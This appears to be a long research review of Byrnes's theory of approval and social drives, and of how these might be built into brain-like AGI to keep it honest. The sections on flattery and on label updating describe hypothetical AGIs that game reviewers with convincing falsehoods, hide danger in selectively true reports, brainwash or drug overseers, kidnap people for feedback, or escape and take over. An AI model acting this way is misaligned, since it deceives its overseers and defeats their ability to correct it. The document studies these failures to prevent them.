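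There is less evidence about whether such changes last. In *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority*, people rated how trustworthy faces looked, then rated them again after a 30-minute break. They moved towards the group's rating in 46% of trials, gave the same rating in 28% and moved away from the group in 26%. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 37 children rated faces again a day later. Their ratings rose by 0.22 points for faces that other children had supposedly rated higher, and fell by 0.05 for faces on which the others had supposedly agreed with them. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and lower ratings from other children had no clear effect. A day is also much shorter than the years for which someone may love wine.

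Other people's opinions can affect wanting as well as judgements of beauty. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* describes a study by Nook and Zaki in which people rated how much they wanted to eat various foods, then moved their ratings closer to other people's after seeing them. In *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010) studied 28 adults who learned what two "expert" reviewers thought of some music. When the experts agreed with a participant's choice, there was activity in a part of the ventral striatum that also responded when the participant received something they valued.

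All these experiments concern agreement rather than approval. The men in the scanner may have enjoyed sharing their peers' taste, but the supposed peers had never heard of them and so couldn't have thought well of them. The results fit Byrnes's theory but don't test the part that makes Approval Reward distinctive.

Even agreement may not be rewarding. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, had 359 people gamble online in groups of three. In each round, the players separately chose one of two shapes, then saw how much each shape paid and what the others had chosen. Both shapes then took on a colour that depended on the result. One colour appeared, for example, when a player lost after making the same choice as both others, and another when a player lost after disagreeing with both. If agreement is rewarding, the value of a colour should change according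 to the rule

V ← V + α[m + γc − V]

where *m* is the money the player receives, *c* is the number of other players who agreed, and γ is how much each agreement is worth. Players should therefore come to prefer the colours that accompany agreement.

The players did conform. In the first experiment, they were more likely to repeat a losing choice if both others had also made it. They rated colours that went with winning money as more pleasant, but didn't come to prefer the colours that went with agreement. A model in which players copied each other's choices without finding agreement rewarding fitted their behaviour better.

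This is some evidence against Byrnes's view that people imitate each other because they want to. It is weaker evidence against Approval Reward, because two unknown players are not friends or idols, and nobody in the game praised anyone. Mauter and Liljeholm accept that reward may matter more where conforming protects people from ostracism or harassment. A better test would pair the colours with praise from someone the player admires. An effect is plausible because *Affective and motivational influences in person perception* reports that people came to value neutral, abstract stimuli after seeing them paired with pleasant social ones.

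### Learning norms without a special drive

Other theories don't use Approval Reward to explain how people come to care about norms. In 2006 Sripada and Stich proposed that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms. One works out which rules the community follows, and another stores them and makes people want to obey them and punish people who break them. Byrnes's theory needs less inborn machinery, because a drive for approval can lead people to like whatever their friends admire.

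Heyes thinks that learning processes found in many animals can explain most of how people learn social norms. One of her arguments is that people easily confuse what is common with what is right. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said it wasn't allowed. Heyes would not expect this if people had a mechanism only for rules about what is allowed.

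Heyes gives the example of a child in Victorian society who learns to stand whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child does it for the smiles and attention that follow. After many repetitions, the feeling of standing up becomes rewarding in itself. As children grow older, other people also teach them to think about what is allowed or forbidden, and to feel guilt and shame. She compares these abilities to reading, which is important in many societies although nobody inherits a mechanism for it.

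Byrnes and Heyes agree that people learn the content of norms through general reinforcement. Heyes accepts that evolution has made humans more sensitive to social rewards. But some of this sensitivity could be learned, since a caregiver's smile often comes with food and warmth. In *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity* (2019), Mistry and Liljeholm similarly suggest that people may value agreement with a few experts more than agreement with many lay people because agreeing with experts has led to reward more often.

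Norm enforcement is harder to explain. A reader objected that Approval Reward could keep a custom of punishment going but couldn't start one. If Carol has never seen anyone punish a liar, she has no reason to think that punishing one will make her look honest. Byrnes replied that punishment begins in ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice gets angry with her. People learn from such quarrels that anger at someone is a sign of disliking what that person is doing. Carol can then get angry at a liar and expect a friend who admires honesty to think better of her.

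Heyes has a simpler explanation for the earliest enforcement, which is that unfamiliar behaviour makes people uncomfortable and therefore less friendly. This could also explain why people mock others for dressing in odd but harmless ways.

The two theories also explain psychopathy differently. Byrnes suspects that many psychopaths have unusually low bodily arousal. In the formula above, a low value of *a* would weaken every social reward but leave hunger normal. Heyes cites evidence that psychopaths are worse at learning in general, even when no norms are involved. If this is the main cause, they should also be slow to learn which of two levers gives food. Both could be true, so finding that psychopaths are poor general learners wouldn't rule out weak social drives.

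The child who stands up for adults would make a better test. Suppose the adults the child most admires say the custom is silly. If some of the child's pleasure came from imagining their approval, that part should disappear as soon as the child believes them, but if all of it came from repetition, as Heyes suggests, the child should keep enjoying standing up for some time.

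## An AGI that wants its supervisor's approval

Imagining someone's approval can keep a person honest when nobody is watching, so programmers might use a similar drive to keep an AGI honest with its supervisor. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) explores this idea through Alex, who takes pride in his honesty, and Hugh, who loves honesty and whom Alex greatly admires. Alex would treasure Hugh's praise, but he wouldn't want to win it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest, even if he were sure the trick would work.

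### Why the trick puts Alex off

Suppose Alex has copied part of a report and considers telling Hugh that he wrote all of it. If the lie works, Hugh will be pleased with Alex next week because he won't know about the copying. But Alex is thinking about the copying as he considers the plan, so the Hugh he imagines knows about it and is appalled. Approval Reward responds to the thought Alex is having now, so the plan feels bad before he has told the lie. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) describes the human reward function as a kind of mind-reader, which other people are not.

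To use invented numbers, Alex's valence guess for the plan might be +4, because praise from Hugh has always been pleasant. When he imagines Hugh's disgust, the innate drive supplies −6, and the override has a weight of 0.6. The actual valence is then 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−6) = −2, and Alex drops the plan. If the lie would also save his job, the guess might be +10. The actual valence would then be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−6) = +0.4, and he would lie. Byrnes accepts that other motives can outweigh Hugh's imagined reaction.

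The real Hugh may be a habitual liar. This makes no difference as long as Alex believes that Hugh loves honesty.

### Later verdicts and present standards

Byrnes regards Alex as a human example of a solution to wireheading that Abram Demski (2018), an AI alignment researcher, discusses in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. Wireheading is when an agent gets a high score by tampering with whatever produces the score. An agent that tries to maximise the future output of its scoring program has a reason to rewrite that program. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The solution is for the agent to judge plans with its current program, which gives a low score to a plan that achieves nothing except a rewrite.

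The hard problem arises when the score depends on a person, whom the agent can deceive or manipulate. Suppose Hugh scores a cleaning robot from 0 to 100.

| Plan | Hugh's verdict afterwards | What Hugh would think of the plan now |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 85 | 85 |
| Push the dirt under the rug | 90 | 10 |
| Drug Hugh so that he loves everything | 100 | 0 |

A robot that maximises Hugh's later verdict will drug him. A robot that judges plans by Hugh's present standards will clean the room.

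The second kind of robot is an approval-directed agent, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur has an overseer, also called Hugh. For each possible action *a*, Arthur estimates R(a), the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)]. Hugh rarely has to rate an action himself, because Arthur predicts his rating.

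Whether Arthur takes a risk can depend on how Hugh rates his actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead give 1 to the best action, 0.9 to an unnecessary detour, and −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that collapses. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 and the detour about 0.90, so Arthur takes the detour.

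Christiano expected small mistakes in such a design to do little harm. If Hugh were bored and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly too, and people would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the fault.

Christiano developed Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA) to make such agents powerful. In this family of methods, AI systems help people oversee more capable successors. Byrnes has never believed these methods would work well, but he thinks the basic idea of approval-directed agents may be viable without them. If a human brain can work like Alex's, a general intelligence can judge its plans by someone else's current standards.

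### A learned stand-in for Hugh

A supervisor can't inspect an AGI's plans one by one. Even a person considers millions of plans a year, and the AGI's plans would consist of concepts in a world model that people can't easily read. So the AGI needs a learned stand-in for Hugh, like the one Alex has, and the stand-in may differ from the real Hugh.

Demski shows how this could happen with a system that learns what "building a bridge" means from labelled examples. It might learn the intended meaning, or it might learn "whatever people labelled as building a bridge during training". The second meaning fits all the labels, including the mistaken ones, so more labels of the same kind can't rule it out. An AGI could similarly take "honest" to mean "what Hugh marked as honest", and see nothing dishonest in a kind of deception Hugh had never marked. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds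 in which nobody labels anything. Hugh could judge a lie in a story without any engineers, for example, but for harder cases the AGI would first have to explain its concepts in terms he understood.

The stand-in may also be unable to judge a plan that the real Hugh wouldn't understand. Byrnes imagines an AGI working on nanotechnology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. Hugh doesn't know what this means, so an accurate copy of him wouldn't either. Christiano saw that an approval-directed chess program would play the moves its overseer thought were good, so its decisions would be limited by whichever of the two was the weaker player. He hoped to strengthen the overseer by letting the imagined Hugh think for a long time, use assistants, and rate the many small steps of a calculation instead of the final move.

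Another answer draws on human pride. Byrnes points out that a physicist might act in ways they imagine Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, although neither could assess an idea in string theory. The imagined observer judges only the physicist's conduct. An AGI could likewise imagine Hugh objecting to its hiding a failed experiment, even if he wouldn't understand the experiment. This would help with honesty, but it wouldn't tell the AGI whether an honestly described experiment was dangerous.

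One commenter proposed rewarding the AGI for explaining its ideas well enough that the simulated Hugh could repeat the experiments. The AGI must have built any new concept out of older ones, some of which Hugh might understand. If no explanation ever worked, the concept might be nonsense. Requiring explanations would probably make the AGI slower, and a competitor might not wait for them.

### Wei Dai's objections

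Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy, questioned how much the example of Alex proves. He asked whether people such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao choose mathematics because others can easily check their work, while good philosophy and long-term strategy are much harder to recognise. If people also struggle to win approval for work that others can't judge, the human example doesn't show that an AGI could avoid the problem. Byrnes thought this was only part of the explanation, since such people also love mathematics. He gave the example of one of his children, who at age eight would interrupt a conversation about politics to tell him something exciting about perfect squares.

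Dai also couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who worked mainly for the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. People in those fields seemed to want approval from living people. His more serious objection was that imagined figures can't correct mistakes about what they approve of. Suppose an AGI gradually comes to imagine that Hugh doesn't mind lies told to foolish people. Hugh might find out and object, but only if he is a real, living person.

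Byrnes replied that he was not offering a plan. If a few people sometimes act on pride even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or sure that the people they care about most will despise them for it, then brains can do this, and he wants to know how. He compared himself to the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built something that didn't look like a bird. This is a fair defence of studying Alex, but it doesn't answer the objection about feedback.

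Dai also suggested that people who do good may be safe partly because of their limits. With von Neumann's intelligence, he himself might have gone into mathematics or computer hardware instead of working on philosophy and strategy. If an AGI were safe only because its developers had limited its intelligence, someone else could copy the design and remove the limit. Another commenter thought that the important limits might be having one body and growing up among people of similar ability, which an AGI might also lack. Byrnes accepted that the argument from human goodness needs many caveats, but still thought that some people make the world better and that AGIs don't have to resemble the average person.

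### Putting the drives into code

An AGI trained by reinforcement learning would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how. He expects that if an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever they saw a robot follow the rules, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules. The button would not be enough to reproduce Approval Reward, which depends on what the agent is thinking, because the engineer can reward only what they see.

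*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more hopeful. It suggests that people constantly simulate others to get along with them, and that this simulation probably already brings a weak drive to fulfil their preferences. On Byrnes's theory, a simulation of Hugh is only a prediction, which a con artist would also need, and doesn't by itself include a drive to fulfil his preferences. *Endogenous Alignment*, a 2026 essay whose author endorses Byrnes's research, likewise holds that adults can teach a one-year-old to say "please" only because of instincts the child already has.

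In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers how programmers might connect social drives to an AGI's concepts of human feelings. They could give the AGI emotions of its own and let it learn to recognise the same feelings in others, as he thinks the brain does. They could also write the emotion concepts by hand, but he suspects this makes little sense because the AGI would have to learn about the countless sights, sounds and situations connected to each concept anyway. He leans towards a third option, labelling concepts that the AGI has learned from videos, though it is unclear whether engineers should keep updating the labels. Any of these methods would be easier with a complete theory of human emotions, which doesn't exist.

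The AGI also has to apply the drives to the right beings. If it excludes people, it may care as little about them as most people care about bacteria, and if it includes teddy bears, it may spend resources on them that people need. Byrnes would use ordinary machine learning to detect human faces and speech, and would reward the AGI for paying attention to people. His instinct is to leave animals out and rely on people's wish to treat them well. This seems risky for animals, because he expects people to have that wish mostly when it requires no sacrifice from them. A commenter suggested that the AGI's concern might also fade with distance, so that it would serve one nation and give little weight to foreigners.

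The AGI could develop sympathy for people by watching videos, but to start wanting their approval, it has to interact with people who react to it. Byrnes suggests conversations in which a person sets a problem, the AGI solves it, and the person says "great!" Programmers could choose whose approval the AGI wants by using software that recognises particular people.

Byrnes would not give an AGI two drives that he thinks humans have. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes angering an enemy pleasant. Both depend on a negative value of *f*, the measure of friendship in the reward formula. Bob's reward for infuriating an enemy was +2.4 because *f* was −0.5. If *f* had a minimum of 0.1, the reward would be −0.48, and he would slightly dislike the person's anger. Byrnes doesn't think an AGI needs spite to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for their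 victims is enough. He also sees no use for loneliness, lust or the drive to feel feared.

Byrnes thinks that people understand each other's feelings partly by briefly having them, so an AGI without spite might misread spiteful people. It might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. One commenter doubted that the friendly and hostile drives would stay separate, because he suspected that the same processes produce both.

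### Balancing sympathy and approval

Sympathy Reward alone could lead an AGI to strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. Approval Reward discourages this, because nearly everyone would be horrified by the plan. Byrnes argues that there should be a range of settings in which sympathy affects what the AGI does without overwhelming everything else.

Let *s* be the strength of Sympathy Reward. Suppose that spending an afternoon helping a stranger has a valence of 4*s* − 1, where the 1 is for the effort, and that drugging everyone has a valence of 10*s* − 6, where the 6 is for the imagined disapproval. The AGI helps the stranger if *s* is above 0.25 and drugs people if it is above 0.6, so a setting of 0.4 would work. But a superintelligence might find a drug that was ten times as pleasant. The second valence would be 100*s* − 6, which is positive once *s* is above 0.06. Unless the imagined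 disapproval grew as well, every setting that made the AGI help the stranger would also make it drug everyone. Byrnes's argument shows that a good setting may exist for a given set of options, but a more capable AGI will have more options.

### Why approval may produce flattery

By July 2026 Byrnes had come to doubt that wanting a particular person's approval would make an AGI honest. In the March example, Alex already associates Hugh with honesty, but an AGI would have to learn what pleases Hugh. Its programmers could choose Hugh as its idol but couldn't control which of his preferences it noticed.

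Suppose Hugh praises the AGI 100 times during training, 70 times for honest work and 30 times for answers that only sounded good. Hugh expressed approval all 100 times, but the AGI was honest only 70 times, so it is likely to want to come across well to him. This is different from wanting to be the kind of AGI he would approve of if he knew everything. Byrnes expects it to behave like a person who craves status and will lie, cheat and steal to get it. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) trace a similar distinction to Adam Smith, who held that someone who cared only about reputation would want only to appear to follow norms. The three researchers believe people also feel an obligation to meet others' expectations, even without expecting a reward.

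Engineers might try to stop the learning after the AGI discovers honest ways to win approval but before it discovers sneaky ones. Byrnes doubts that the honest ways would come first, since seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

Changing when the AGI wants people's approval wouldn't solve the problem. If people ask for a plan to keep superintelligent AI safe, an AGI that wants them to be pleased today will write a convincing plan, whether or not it would work. Experts already disagree about which safety plans would work, so some of them must find bad plans convincing. An AGI that wants people to be pleased in the long run is worse, because it has a reason to take over the world and brainwash them. Byrnes also considers an AGI that takes pride in being helpful. But most people don't think it is kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who would rather drop the subject, so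 an AGI that shared this idea of helpfulness would still flatter people.

### Pride in finding out the truth

Byrnes now prefers to start from a desire that has nothing to do with people, by giving the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding things. A love of wine could turn into pride in knowing about wine. On the same desire-first path, delight in understanding would lead the AGI to admire people who explain things clearly and to take pride in being honest and insightful itself. Disliking confusion would not make the AGI safe by itself, because any capable agent wants to understand its surroundings, and it could keep what it learned to itself or use it against people.

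His main evidence is his own character. He says he has an intense urge to share whatever he thinks he has worked out, and that this shows in his job and in every major hobby since childhood. He thinks many people who do good AI safety work are similar. He also admits that he may like the idea partly because it feels familiar. One person's introspection can suggest a mechanism, but it can't show that the dislike of confusion came first or that it produced the honesty.

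He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to every book and website, think perhaps 100 times as fast as he does about how the world could protect itself from dangerous superintelligence, and discuss the options with people. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that everything else he can think of seems worse. He would still give the AGI some desire for real people's approval, because it has to want to share its ideas with them and because this desire can support respect for democratic fairness.

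The design is also strange. It relies on two separate drives that interact through a kind of cross-talk that Byrnes doesn't fully understand. He says he would never have thought of it without the human example. He finds this somewhat encouraging because there may be a simpler principle behind the design that would suggest better ones, but he also worries that something so convoluted would break down in unfamiliar conditions.

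A neat but false explanation can relieve confusion as well as a true one, so the innate drive might reward the AGI for believing it. Byrnes notes that people with temperaments like his disagree about many things. He hopes an AGI could want the truth more than any human does and be better at finding it. Even then, people might ignore its advice, especially if it recommended something drastic. It could earn trust by making good forecasts or solving math problems. Being very persuasive would also help, but it would make a mistaken or dishonest AGI more dangerous.

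The AGI must also care about the future to the right degree. If it cares too little, it may work on questions that don't matter, and if it cares too much, it may escape and deal with the danger itself. Byrnes tentatively thinks this balance is possible, because some people seem to manage it.

### Whether pride survives great power

People are honest with each other partly because they might get caught lying, and a superintelligent AGI might be certain that it wouldn't get caught. Byrnes went back and forth on this problem for a long time and presents it as an argument between his own pessimistic and optimistic sides.

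The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that as an AGI became more capable, it would find lies for which getting caught was almost inconceivable, and that picture would stop coming to mind. If the AGI also wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains so that they adored it more than any human can now adore anyone. The optimist answers that wanting to look good to an imagined observer gives people no reason to brainwash anybody.

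The pessimist thinks such pride needs occasional contact with real people who might object, since unchecked power tends to corrupt. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. If humans do need this contact, engineers might find the mechanism responsible and change it in an AGI. But Lee still depended on millions of people, so his case is weak evidence about an AGI that needs nobody.

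The theory in *Pride*, from the UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology, adds to the pessimist's case. Our foraging ancestors' survival depended on how much others valued them, and the theory proposes that feelings such as pride help people weigh the social consequences of their actions. If an AGI's pride worked this way and tracked the AGI's real situation, it might fade once other people's opinions no longer had consequences for the AGI. Byrnes's Approval Reward needn't fade this way, because it makes approval pleasant to imagine even when it brings no benefit.

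The optimist then examines Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet annoying people in public hardly bothers him when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he mainly fears failing to be honest and correct, qualities he takes pride in. A commenter replied that being right may come with a faint expectation that others will eventually agree. If so, Byrnes may still be relying on approval from a later audience.

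Fear of getting caught would be a poor substitute for pride, because an AGI with only this fear could wait for a plan that was almost sure to succeed. Another commenter trusted caution more, citing a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley for AIs so averse to risk that they would accept a small guaranteed payment instead of gambling on a takeover. Byrnes responded with the example of an AGI that people consult about how to stop a rival superintelligence. Suppose that a rebellion would succeed half the time, that people would follow honest advice with probability X, and that the AGI loses everything if the rebellion fails or the advice is ignored. Honest advice is then worse than rebelling unless X is above 50%, because a successful rebel gains more than a successful adviser. Flattering advice earns a safe payment today. The commenter answered that people could let the AGI act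 without checking its plans, which would bring X close to 100%. Byrnes thought this would mean releasing an AGI without knowing that it shared their aims.

An AGI might also change the imagined judge. One reader of *6 reasons* reported replacing the abstract person whose approval they used to imagine with a fictional type of person they chose themselves. They began to feel proud of acting selfishly, which had almost never happened before, and described the result as a mess. An AGI that could rewrite its own code might do this more thoroughly. It could also slowly shift what the real Hugh and everyone else considered honest. The optimist expects an AGI that is proud of its honesty to foresee this and refuse, but it would do so only if its pride extended to the distant effects of many small, acceptable steps.

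Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain designs, and he is very concerned that Approval Reward won't work in an AGI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for a less demanding standard in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, where an AI's virtues needn't resemble human ones as long as it behaves safely whenever it actually gets a chance to go rogue. On this view, developers could make the task easier by keeping the AGI out of extreme situations, starting with limiting it to read-only internet access. But a superhuman AGI that talked to people could probably convince them of almost anything, so it would have great power over them from its first conversation.

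## What happens to a liking for honesty when beliefs change

An AGI that learned to like honesty in training would keep learning about the world afterwards, and some of what it learned could change what honesty meant to it. Suppose engineers have a brain-like AGI write research reports, and reviewers label each one "honest" or "dishonest". The reward function turns these labels into actual valence, +10 for "honest" and −10 for "dishonest". After a few thousand reports, the AGI finds the thought of giving a plain account appealing and the thought of misleading someone unappealing. The engineers then have to decide whether new labels should keep changing what it likes.

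In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this a dilemma and says both options feel unacceptable. If the labels keep adjusting valence, the AGI will come to like whatever earns the label "honest", which in new circumstances may no longer be honesty. If the adjustment stops, the AGI's world model will still change, and the old liking will end up applying to something else.

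### Likings that follow reward

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, distinguishes two kinds of learning that he thinks run throughout a person's life. One adds beliefs without changing desires, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other, which he calls "sculpting", changes desires, as when someone tries a new activity and enjoys it. Over-sculpting makes an agent's desires fit its reward function too well, including the function's mistakes. Under-sculpting stops the process early and leaves the agent with whatever desires it has at that point.

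The woman who turned off her jazz record while depressed shows how sculpting can remove a liking. She still knows the tune and remembers loving it, but her valence guess for playing it has fallen. The lower guess may apply only to her present mood, so jazz could appeal to her again when she recovers.

A child who gets sick from overeating sweets also loses a liking for them. In a comment exchange under *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes says that the sickness simply changes what the child wants. A commenter accepts this mechanism but thinks the account is incomplete, because the liking had served the child's health all along, although the child was too young to know it. In the commenter's view, the sickness therefore helped the child's tastes mature.

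The two descriptions suggest different attitudes to further learning. Byrnes jokes that people who uploaded their brains to a computer could delete the routine that makes overeating feel bad and so keep their love of sweets. On the commenter's view, this would remove a useful source of correction. The commenter has a good case about the child, because natural selection made nausea a fairly reliable sign that something was harmful. But the AGI's labels are a reliable sign of dishonesty only when its reviewers can tell that a report is misleading.

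### If the labels keep coming

Suppose the AGI moves from familiar chemistry to a new kind of material that its reviewers don't understand. Plain accounts confuse them and make them suspect that the AGI is hiding something, so they label only 40% of these accounts "honest". While looking for a clearer way to explain itself, the AGI tries a neat account that happens to be false. The reviewers find such accounts easy to follow and label 95% of them "honest". The average label is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 for a plain account and 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 for a false one.

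With a learning rate of 0.1, valence guesses that start at 8 for the plain account and 0 for the false one would on average change as follows.

| Reports of each kind | Plain account | False account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 16 | −0.1 | 7.3 |

After six reports of each kind, the AGI prefers the false account. It may know that the account is false, and it could still define honesty as well as before. If it has learned this only about the new material, as the jazz listener may have learned only about her present mood, it will still write honest reports about familiar chemistry, and engineers who test it on subjects they understand will find nothing wrong.

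This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone aims at it. Byrnes also gives a more violent example of an AGI that gets reward from human feedback and kidnaps people's families to force them to give positive feedback. He compares learning to a river that "wants to flow into the sea". Engineers who block one route to the reward should expect the system to learn another.

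Developers might hope to stop providing labels after the AGI has learned honesty but before it has learned to exploit its reviewers. Statisticians use a similar method, called early stopping, when they fit a model to noisy data. It works when the true pattern is simple, because the model fits that pattern before it fits the noise. Byrnes doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require modeling the other person's beliefs. He expects the AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, in which case there may be no good time to stop.

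One commenter on *Perils* doubted that a desire not to get caught would matter much in a very capable AGI. The commenter argued that such an AGI would mislead people because its plans for other goals required it, and would avoid getting caught for the same reason. Byrnes answered that an agent can avoid something both because it interferes with other goals and because the agent dislikes it, as a runner may avoid stubbing a toe both because it would spoil a marathon and because it hurts.

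### If the labels stop

Now suppose the engineers stop the labels before the AGI starts work on the new material, and fix the valence of "honesty" at 8. The AGI can no longer learn to prefer the false account because reviewers like it. But Byrnes thinks of a concept as a loose bundle of associations that changes as the agent learns. In training, an honest report always contained true sentences, left its readers with accurate beliefs, and let them make up their own minds.

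Years later, the AGI knows enough psychology to predict what each reviewer will conclude from any selection of facts. It can now write a report on a dangerous reactor that contains only true sentences but orders the facts so that the reviewers think the reactor is safe. It can also write one that gives them an accurate idea of the danger but includes a false simplification. If its concept of honesty has come to depend mainly on whether sentences are true, honesty might have a weight of 0.5 in the thought of writing the first report and 0 in the thought of writing the second. The valence of honesty is still 8, so the concept contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the first thought and nothing to the second. The AGI would then choose the report that hides the danger.

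The third feature, that readers make up their own minds, may cause even more trouble. In May 2026, Byrnes argued in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that it is very hard to find a principled difference between counseling people and manipulating them, because people's goals are partly unsettled and anyone who talks to them can change those goals. An AGI might start out liking counsel and disliking manipulation, then conclude that there is no real difference between them.

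Byrnes isn't sure what an AGI would do when its concepts stopped fitting. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the old concept with new ones. The new concepts would start with a valence of 0, so the AGI would become indifferent to what it used to care about. His example is an AGI that likes being helpful and considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which would be helpful in some ways and not in others.

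A person in this position can consider the case from several sides and notice how each feels, because their social drives still respond. Byrnes thinks this makes people too confident that an AGI would extend a concept sensibly. Many words are partly synonyms for "good" or "bad", as when a speaker calls himself firm and someone else obstinate. When people ask whether a strange future counts as "human flourishing", they are largely asking whether it seems good to them. "Honest" probably works similarly. Someone who decides that a tactful silence was honest may be relying on their feeling that it was kind. An AGI with a fixed liking and no social drives could rely only on the associations.

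One commenter replied that Anthropic's Claude Opus already reasons well about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from its training. Byrnes answered that he may have been thinking about this point the wrong way, but he still thinks today's language models are fine mainly because they imitate people, which a brain-like AGI would not do automatically.

An agent can also find a way around a fixed dislike. The commenter who had doubted the importance of not getting caught described someone whose shortest walk to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. This person dislikes the smell but doesn't mind wearing a mask that filters it out. If an AGI's dislike of misleading people worked like that, the AGI might arrange its work so that it never thought "I am misleading someone", for example by letting a separate program choose which facts to include. The commenter thought the dislike would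 be more robust if it covered the AGI's whole future, because the AGI would then also dislike a plan to stop noticing its own deception.

### Values whose objects disappear

The problem of a goal that no longer fits an agent's picture of the world predates Byrnes's work. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered agents that define their goals in terms of an ontology, the set of things their world model contains. If such an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan.

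Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, gives the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model contains everyday objects such as coins, sofas and pets. A prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal refers to coins and its new model contains only particles. Dai thinks people face a similar problem. We treat pain as though it were a label attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. Someone can be selfish just by treating the thing marked "self" in their world model differently from everything else. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself to be selfish.

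Dai suggests that people avoid the robot's fate by keeping their everyday model and adding physics only where it helps them predict something, so they never have to work out which movements of particles count as pain. He calls this clever but doubts that it would still work in a future where people had huge numbers of copies of themselves or merged into group minds. He also thinks there may be no principled way to translate the old values into the new model. One reader saw no crisis, because learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it difficult to eat them.

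The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human case. Dai considers it mild at most, because the believer's new picture of the world is much the same as the old one, with people and matter but no gods. But a commenter argued that finding out something isn't real is harder than finding out it isn't fundamental. Someone who learns that an apple is made of atoms can still eat it, but someone who lived to please God and stops believing no longer has anyone to please.

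The commenter's distinction helps explain what happens to the AGI's liking for honesty. If the AGI discovers that beliefs are patterns of activity in neurons, it can still care whether a reader's beliefs are accurate, because the patterns exist. But if it concludes that nobody ever makes up their own mind free of other people's influence, part of its liking is for something it no longer believes exists.

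Another of Dai's readers described coming to think that the universe had no meaning and feeling depressed for about two weeks. They then decided that they cared about things simply because they were built to, and enjoyed life more than before. This recovery makes sense on Byrnes's theory, because food, company and curiosity would have kept producing reward whatever the person believed about meaning. Such rewards would not help an AGI recover in this way if its engineers had switched off all further changes to its likings.

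### Why people don't learn to hurt distant aliens

Engineers can allow updating in some situations and not others. Byrnes proposed in *Perils* that human compassion depends on this kind of selective updating, and he illustrated it with a thought experiment. Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will slightly annoy an alien so far away that no signal could ever pass between them, and 100,000 people will never catch HIV. Nobody will ever know, and he presses it. Omega returns each day with a worse offer. Byrnes refuses on the tenth day, when the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse.

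An AGI that gets reward only for what its supervisors can see might not refuse. Each time it broke a small rule without getting caught, it would gain something and lose nothing, so it would learn to like breaking rules in secret and move on to bigger ones. Byrnes doesn't learn this from Omega because he knows the aliens would suffer, and that thought is itself as immediately unpleasant to him as stubbing a toe.

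He suggested that this reaction lasts because of how the brain trains it. A learned predictor detects when a person is thinking about someone else. It updates only when innate detectors register a real face, voice or touch, but it responds at other times too. Thinking about an absent friend can therefore cause sympathy, and the predictor never learns from the friend's absence to stop responding.

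A commenter guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button. He also thought that the police and people's dependence on each other do more to explain why people usually behave well than Byrnes allows. Byrnes agreed. He uses the example only to show that a brain can work this way, and makes no claim about how many brains do.

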